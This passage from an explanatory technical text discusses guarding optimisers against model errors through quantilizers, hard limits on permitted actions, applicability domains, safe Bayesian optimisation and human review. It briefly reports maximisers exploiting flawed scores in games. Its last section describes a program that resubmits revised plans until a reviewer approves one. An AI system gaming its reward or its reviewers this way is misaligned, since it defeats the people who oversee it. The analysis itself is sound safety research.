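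They then assume that errors affect only a limited number of states and that high rewards are common. More precisely, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for any δ, at most a share δ of states has a true reward below δ. The agent can reach any state and stay there. Suppose that it picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least δ. If a share p of all states has false rewards, these make up at most p/(1 − δ) of the states it picks from, which gives

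average true reward ≥ δ × [ 1 − p/(1 − δ) ]

The right-hand side is largest when δ = 1 − √p, where it equals (1 − √p)². If 1% of states have false rewards, an agent that picks among states with an observed reward of at least 0.9 gets an average true reward of at least 0.81, while a maximiser might settle in a false state and get nothing.

This bound depends on the number of false states, and it works because the worst of them is worth 0. In the same example, up to 10% of the agent's picks could be false states, so if those were disasters worth −1,000 each, the average could be about −99. Everitt and colleagues also concede that, outside toy problems, agents typically can't stay in any state they like.

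### Few experiments

Few experiments have tested quantilizers directly. Everitt and colleagues illustrated their results with some simple simulations. Carey ran a larger comparison on three video-game-like tasks, each with a flawed score:

- In a task with a car between two hills, the score rewarded being far to the right, and the true goal was to reach the finish quickly. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing.
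- In a task with a one-legged hopping robot, the score rewarded leaning forward, and the true goal was to stay up and move forward. The maximiser leaned over and fell.
- In a pinball game, the score was the game's own, and the true goal also penalised trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximiser trapped the ball.

Recordings of people playing each game provided the reference policy. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate only the fraction q of recordings with the highest flawed scores, with q ranging from 50% down to 1%. Carey compared them with an imitator of all the recordings and with a maximiser trained by reinforcement learning.

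The quantilizers achieved more of the true goal than the maximiser in all three tasks. In the hopping robot task, the quantilizer with q = 1% also clearly beat plain imitation, but larger values of q made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The experiments don't match the theory well, since only the pinball task had the limit on hidden benefits that the guarantee requires.

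A shortage of data may be part of the reason. The top 1% contained only about 38 of the 3,835 recordings for the hopping robot, 9 of the 901 for the car and 4 of the 380 for pinball. The networks also only approximated a quantilizer, and the bound doesn't cover mistakes in imitation. None of the experiments involved a rare, severe harm. They are reasonable evidence that quantilizing avoids the worst results of maximising, but weak evidence that it improves on the people it imitates.

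LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on an online forum, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A contributor to the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought wrote that how to train one is an open problem. Drawing samples and ranking them works when q is moderate, but each decision takes at least 1/q samples, so a q of one in a billion would need at least a billion. A system could reach such rare actions faster by searching directly for high scores, but it would then need another way to ensure that it picks among them at random and in the right proportions.

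## Limiting the search to actions the model has been tested on

Quantilizers and distance penalties limit how much the search can raise the probability of choosing an untested action, while a *hard limit* rules such actions out. Developers choose a permitted set, and the search returns the highest-scoring action in that set, however large the predicted benefit of actions outside it. A penalty of fixed size is weaker because a high enough predicted value can outweigh it. In the traffic example with an uncertainty weight of λ = 2, an unusual plan beats the best familiar one once its predicted value exceeds about 13.3, and a large enough search will find such a plan.

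If the city permits only the 9,900 familiar plans, the computer picks one worth about 3.4 instead of an unusual one worth −1.5. The engineers only need to know which plans are unusual, not how large the prediction errors on those plans are. But they have to sort the plans almost perfectly, because if they wrongly permit just one of the 100 unusual plans, the computer picks it about 11% of the time. The optimiser's curse still applies inside the permitted set, where the chosen plan has a predicted value of 4.3 but is worth only about 3.4.

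Ideally, the optimiser would choose only from tested actions. In practice, engineers usually have records of past actions and need a rule for deciding which new actions are close enough to those to allow.

### Ways to draw the boundary

The simplest rule is a list of permitted actions. A list of complete plans that the city has already run is fairly reliable but allows nothing new. If the list instead contains single steps that a program may combine, some combinations will be untested. For example, chemists dilute a strong acid by pouring it slowly into water. Reversing the order, by pouring water into concentrated acid, can make the mixture boil and spray. The failed plans in Tian and colleagues' wall task also combined steps in untested ways.

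A distance threshold permits any action, including a new one, that is close enough to a recorded action. It assumes that similar actions have similar effects, which isn't true of narrowing a bridge and closing it. A density threshold requires many records nearby, so one unusual record isn't enough to permit every action near it. It can exclude an action that engineers tested carefully but only a few times, and it can permit a common action whose harms nobody recorded.

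#### The convex hull of past data

Another rule permits every weighted average of recorded actions. If the recorded actions are x₁, x₂ and so on, an action x is permitted when

x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1

This set is the *convex hull* of the records. If a city has run a junction with 30 and with 60 seconds of green light, the hull contains every setting in between. The rule fails when the records surround a gap of untested, harmful actions. For example, if the records show drivers passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the hull also includes driving straight into it.

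In *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021) limited searches to the hull of the records when a learned model supplied one of the constraints. To exclude gaps in the data, they suggested sorting the records into clusters and permitting only actions inside a cluster's hull.

They tested the method on a simplified World Food Programme problem: finding the cheapest food supply for Syria that meets nutritional needs and is palatable enough to eat. The models learned to predict palatability, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 121,589 simulated food baskets. A formula based on experts' advice supplied the true values, so the researchers could check every basket the search chose. They ran 100 searches with different costs. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in predicted palatability, calculated from the published squared errors.

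| Model | Held-out baskets | Chosen baskets, no limit | Chosen baskets, inside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Decision tree | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Neural network | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Without the limit, the boosted trees' error was about half the scale on the baskets the search chose, but only 0.08 on held-out baskets. Limiting the search to the hull removed most of this extra error. Some of it remained for both tree models, as one would expect if the search still favours overrated baskets among the permitted ones.

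The limit also increased the search time with boosted trees from half a second to a minute. Sorting the baskets into 50 clusters cut that time by 89% and raised the cost of the food by less than 0.25% on average. Maragno and colleagues also tested allowing baskets slightly outside the hull. True palatability stayed around the required 0.5 as long as this margin was below 0.25 units. They could find this threshold only because they had a formula for true palatability.

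Their second problem was to design chemotherapy for groups of patients with advanced stomach cancer. The data record each drug as 1 if a group received it and 0 if not. A weighted average of zeros and ones is 0 or 1 only if all the averaged records agree. The hull therefore permits only drug combinations used in an earlier trial, though the doses can be new.

This rules out untested combinations of drugs, but it still allows tested treatments for kinds of patients they weren't tested on. The researchers drew the hull around treatments alone, because the patient data included the year of the study and every future year would have fallen outside. A regimen tested only in younger patients could therefore be permitted for older ones.

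The program maximised predicted survival while limiting the predicted rate of each serious side effect. A separate set of models, trained on all the data, predicted average survival of 12.1 months under the proposed regimens, compared with 10.9 under the treatments the patients actually received. No patient received the proposed regimens. A limit on total harm can allow one kind of harm to increase. When the program limited only the overall rate of side effects, predicted survival rose to 12.5 months, but the share of groups within the limit for blood toxicity fell to 71%, from 81% under the actual treatments.

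#### A generator trained on recorded actions

Developers can also train a generator on recorded actions and have the search score only the actions the generator proposes, as the improved planner for the maze robot did. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for robot arms. The arm follows a trusted policy until a monitor estimates that the arm has stopped making progress. A planner then searches for a short correction and returns control to the policy.

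A correction consists of ten actions with six numbers each, or 60 numbers in total, but 13 directions account for 98% of the variance in the recorded sequences. The planner starts from the trusted policy's proposal and changes it only along those directions. On ten simulated kitchen tasks, the whole system raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. On four of the tasks, replacing the recorded directions with smooth random variation lowered the success rate from 80.9% to 76.2%.

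The restriction reduced exploitation of the world model's errors but didn't eliminate it. In one task, the model predicted success for grasps of a thin wine bottle that failed, and the arm sometimes knocked the bottle over. Across 3,000 trials, the corrections led to success in 369 that would have failed and failure in 102 that would have succeeded. Limiting directions also doesn't by itself stop the planner from moving unusually far along a familiar one.

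### Applicability domains in chemistry

Regulators have required something like a boundary for chemical predictions for two decades. They call it the applicability domain, and it is one of five requirements in OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004). The others are a defined effect to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, measures of accuracy and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism.

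A valid model can still give an invalid result for a particular substance, so the later OECD framework adds checks on each prediction, including whether the substance lies inside the model's domain. Assessors can use these rules to judge how far to trust a prediction, but the rules don't stop a design program from searching outside that domain.

Such programs do exploit bad predictions. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a review of computer-aided drug design, gives the example of docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. A program can raise the score by attaching long, flexible chains that touch the protein in more places, but these chains also make the molecule harder to produce and less able to enter cells.

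#### A design program that stays inside its domains

Yoshizawa and colleagues built DyRAMO, a program that confines the search to the domains of several predictors at once. They used it to design molecules that block EGFR, a protein targeted by some cancer drugs. The molecules also had to resist breakdown by the body and pass through cell membranes. A separate model predicted each of the three properties.

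The program measures the similarity of two molecules by dividing the number of structural features they share by the number that appear in either. If sᵢ is a new molecule's similarity to its closest match in the training data for property i, ρᵢ is the required level, vᵢ is the predicted quality from 0 to 1 and wᵢ is the property's weight, then

reward = (v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × v₃^w₃)^(1/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)) if sᵢ ≥ ρᵢ for every property

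reward = 0 otherwise

A molecule outside even one of the domains gets a reward of 0, however good its predicted properties are. This works because the reward can't be negative. In the city, many plans have negative predicted values, so giving every forbidden plan a score of 0 would rank it above permitted plans with negative values.

The required levels are hard to set in advance, because strict ones may leave the three domains with no overlap. DyRAMO therefore runs the whole design process repeatedly with different levels and rates each run by

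(strictness₁ × strictness₂ × strictness₃)^(1/3) × average reward of the best 10% of molecules

where each strictness is the required level rescaled to between 0 and 1. With 80 possible levels for each property there are 512,000 combinations. Each search tried 40 of them, ten at random and 30 chosen by a method that learns from earlier runs. Its rating reached about 0.38, while purely random choices stayed between 0 and 0.2.

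The chosen levels were 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for resisting breakdown and 0.43 for passing through membranes. Many of the resulting molecules contained a structure typical of known EGFR drugs. Without the limit, predicted quality also rose, but the molecules looked very different from both the training data and known drugs.

Yoshizawa and colleagues tested whether the program could go beyond its data by removing the approved EGFR drugs from the training sets. It still produced one of them, gefitinib. In another test, they made the domains overlap less by removing 777 molecules that were similar across the three training sets. The program again recovered some known EGFR blockers it had not been trained on. These rediscoveries are good evidence that a limited search can find useful new molecules, although the researchers did not report laboratory tests of the entirely new molecules.

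DyRAMO's limit is also absolute only within a single run, where no predicted benefit can outweigh it. The program compares runs by multiplying the limit's strictness by the predicted reward, so a high enough predicted reward can justify a looser limit.

This matters most when designers add checks for harm. In a version with 13 properties, the program also had to avoid molecules that block any of eight related proteins or a channel that helps control heart rhythm. More domains had to overlap, and most of the chosen levels were low. A designer worried about a particular harm could fix a strict level for its predictor and let the program adjust only the others. The search might then find nothing, but it wouldn't loosen the check on that harm to get a better score.

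### What a hard limit costs

Limiting the search excludes every good action outside the limit. In the original traffic example, the benefit outweighs this loss. But suppose the true values of unusual plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, as large as the prediction error. Their predictions then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1, and the best of 100 has a predicted value of about 17.7. Shrinkage halves this, so the plan is worth about 8.9 on average. A search limited to familiar plans would yield only 3.4, a loss of 5.5 units.

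If the city considered the two cases equally likely, an unlimited search would be worth about 3.7 on average and a limited one 3.4, but the unlimited search would lead to a bad plan half the time. If the true values of unusual plans have a mean of 0, the limited search gives better results when their standard deviation is below about 2.8. Nobody can estimate that standard deviation well without trying some unusual plans.

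The loss from limiting the search also depends on the search's purpose. A city that wants slightly better signal timings loses little by staying with familiar plans, but the antibiotic researchers would have missed most of what they were looking for.

### Letting the permitted set grow

A permitted set can start small and expand as results come in. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, developed an algorithm called SafeOpt for doing this without trying an unsafe action on the way. Its user supplies a few actions known to be safe, a minimum acceptable value h, and a limit L on how fast the true value can change with distance. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

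1. For each action, calculate a range that very probably contains its true value, using the trials so far.
2. Permit a new action if some permitted action has a lower bound of at least h + L × (distance between the two).
3. Among the permitted actions, keep those that might be the best and those whose trial might allow the set to grow.
4. Try the most uncertain of these and record the result.

Suppose a junction has 60 seconds of green light, its value must not fall below 0, and each second added or removed can change the value by at most 0.5. If the lower bound on the value at 60 seconds is 3, every setting from 54 to 66 seconds is permitted. If trials at 66 seconds then give a lower bound of 2, the permitted range extends to 70 seconds.

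Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every trial is safe and the algorithm comes close to the best action it can safely reach, which may not be the best action overall. For example, if settings between 75 and 80 seconds are unsafe, the algorithm will never get to 90 seconds, even if that setting is excellent.

SafeOpt was tested on film ratings and on records of electrical stimulation in rats with spinal injuries, where bad settings are often painful. It very rarely chose an option below the threshold, while a standard method without the safety rule soon did.

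#### The smoothness assumption

The guarantee requires that the true value change no faster than L. Its RKHS norm, a measure of roughness, must also stay below a known bound, which determines how wide the ranges in step 1 have to be.

In practice, programmers have replaced the proper width with a simple rule, such as two standard deviations on either side of the prediction. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested that rule by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function, with a correct value of L. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe action in 2,862 of the runs.

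Using the proper width restores the guarantee, but only if the bound on roughness is right. According to Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, engineers currently have no way to derive that bound from what they usually know about a machine. They propose a version that relies only on L and on a maximum measurement error E. It permits a new action if

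measured value − E − L × distance ≥ h

Engineers can sometimes get L from physics or a detailed simulation, but they can't safely estimate it from trials, because those trials would already have to be safe.

Neither version suits the harms that cause the most concern. Closing the last lane of a bridge can do far more damage than closing the one before, so L would have to be enormous, and almost nothing new would be permitted. Rare harms cause a similar problem, as with the earlier junction layout, which causes 10,000 units of harm on one day in 1,000. E would have to be about 10,000 to cover such a day, and then no single trial could show that an action is safe. If engineers set E from a few uneventful weeks of data, the layout would pass even though it does net harm on average.

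#### Staged failures and practice data

Developers can also widen the tested region by causing failures where they do no damage. For SAFER, the self-driving planner, Qu and colleagues recorded about 600 hours of simulated driving by an expert program and 13 partly trained ones. They added random errors and late braking, triggered only while the car could still stop in time. The records contain 30,566 collisions. They also recorded the action the expert program would have taken at each moment, so the data cover both the results of mistakes and how to correct them.

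The planner has no hard limit, but a developer could use such data to extend one. The table shows results on 76 simulated routes, and each row adds to the one above. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

| System | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert | 0.65 | 19.5 |
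| Planning with the world model | 0.62 | 20.6 |
| Penalty for predicted collisions | 0.70 | 12.7 |
| Retraining on the planner's own driving | 0.77 | 8.8 |
| More staged encounters with pedestrians | 0.80 | 5.5 |

All the systems learned from staged failures, so the first four rows don't show how much the staging contributed. The last row is a better test of that. The researchers had found that pedestrian encounters were poorly covered, so they added 6.5 million time steps of driving, including scenes in which pedestrians stepped in front of the car. Collisions with pedestrians fell by more than a third, but the car got stuck on 11.0% of routes instead of 6.6%. The overall score rose, though this could be due to chance.

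Extra coverage in one place didn't always help in another. Retraining on the planner's own driving raised scores in the four towns where it had driven, but not in two towns where it hadn't.

Recordings of people operating a robot can also help. Crosby and colleagues gave their robot's planner 53 minutes of such recordings, mostly from other tasks. Success at opening a drawer rose by 27.0 percentage points with the recordings, compared with 14.7 without them. The researchers attribute the difference to the wider range of situations and actions in the recordings.

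### When no permitted action is good enough

A limited search can fail to find any acceptable action. In the chemotherapy study, no permitted regimen met the limits on side effects for some patient groups. The published percentages are consistent with results for 85 of the 96 groups, which would leave 11 without a recommendation. Maragno and colleagues suggest checking, with advice from doctors, what would have to change, which could mean accepting more side effects or permitting treatments further from past ones. If the program loosened the limits by itself whenever it found nothing, they would no longer be hard limits.

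#### Doing nothing

Doing nothing by default sometimes has worse consequences than acting, even when the current situation seems well tested. In the kitchen tasks, the robot arm's trusted policy would have failed about 820 times in 3,000 trials if left alone, and the planner's corrections prevented far more failures than they caused.

A default can also be safe in one situation and harmful in another. Staying still would have been right for the Cruise taxi with a pedestrian trapped underneath, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Qu and colleagues had trained their harm predictor on the rule that braking harder should never raise the predicted risk of a collision. They dropped the rule when they retrained the planner in a second simulator, where braking could cause a rear-end collision because the other cars replay recorded journeys without reacting to the planner's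 car.

The current traffic plan has likewise been tested only in conditions in which the city has run it. If a flood closes a main road, leaving the signals unchanged is also an untested action. Developers should therefore predict the harm of doing nothing and compare it with that of the alternatives.

#### Running a small trial

A trial can recover much of the value lost to a hard limit. Suppose the city tries the best-looking unusual plan for one week, then keeps the better of that plan and the best familiar one. If a week is enough to reveal the plan's true value for the year, the city ends up with about 9.0 in the case where unusual plans vary widely. In the original case, it returns to the familiar plan, and the bad week lowers its result for the year by only about 0.1.

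This works only if a one-week trial can't do lasting damage. The trial also has to be large enough to reveal the harm. A harm that occurs on one day in 1,000 probably won't appear in a week, and closing a bridge on a quiet Sunday provides little evidence about the effect on ambulances in Monday's rush hour. Some harms appear only at full scale, as when many drivers switch to the same side street.

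#### Asking a person

People can use information that the model lacks. COM's *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity*, from a committee that advises the UK government on chemicals that damage DNA, recommends combining computer predictions with experimental data and expert review. People deciding which chemicals to approve have time to do this. A driving planner that acts ten times a second can't wait for a person to respond, so it needs a fallback that works until someone does.

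The system also has to recognise when to ask. The robot's monitor raised an alarm in 94% of the trials that the trusted policy would have failed, but also in 16% of those it would have completed. In tests with a real arm opening a lunchbox, every failure came after at least one alarm. Detecting trouble was much easier than fixing it, as only 14 of the 34 trials with an alarm ended in success.

A reviewer's judgement may be as untested as the model's predictions. A traffic engineer who has assessed hundreds of signal changes may never have found out whether an assessment of a bridge closure was right. Reviewers often rely on the same records as the model, so they can miss the same harms. A reviewer who sees only the predicted results is unlikely to notice any harms missing from them.

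Suppose that 20% of the plans sent for review are seriously harmful and that the reviewer approves 95% of the rest. If the reviewer catches 90% of the harmful plans, as they do when the plans are familiar, about 2.6% of approved plans are harmful. If the reviewer catches only half of them because they are unusual, about 12% of approved plans are harmful. The city could measure how the catch rate differs by giving reviewers unusual plans from other cities, where the outcomes are already known.

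Review also gets weaker if the program can keep submitting revised plans. If each slightly changed version of a harmful plan has an independent 10% chance of approval, 22 versions give a 90% chance that at least one gets through. The search is then optimising for the reviewer's approval too. The city can reduce this risk by limiting resubmissions and showing the reviewer all earlier versions with the reasons they were rejected.
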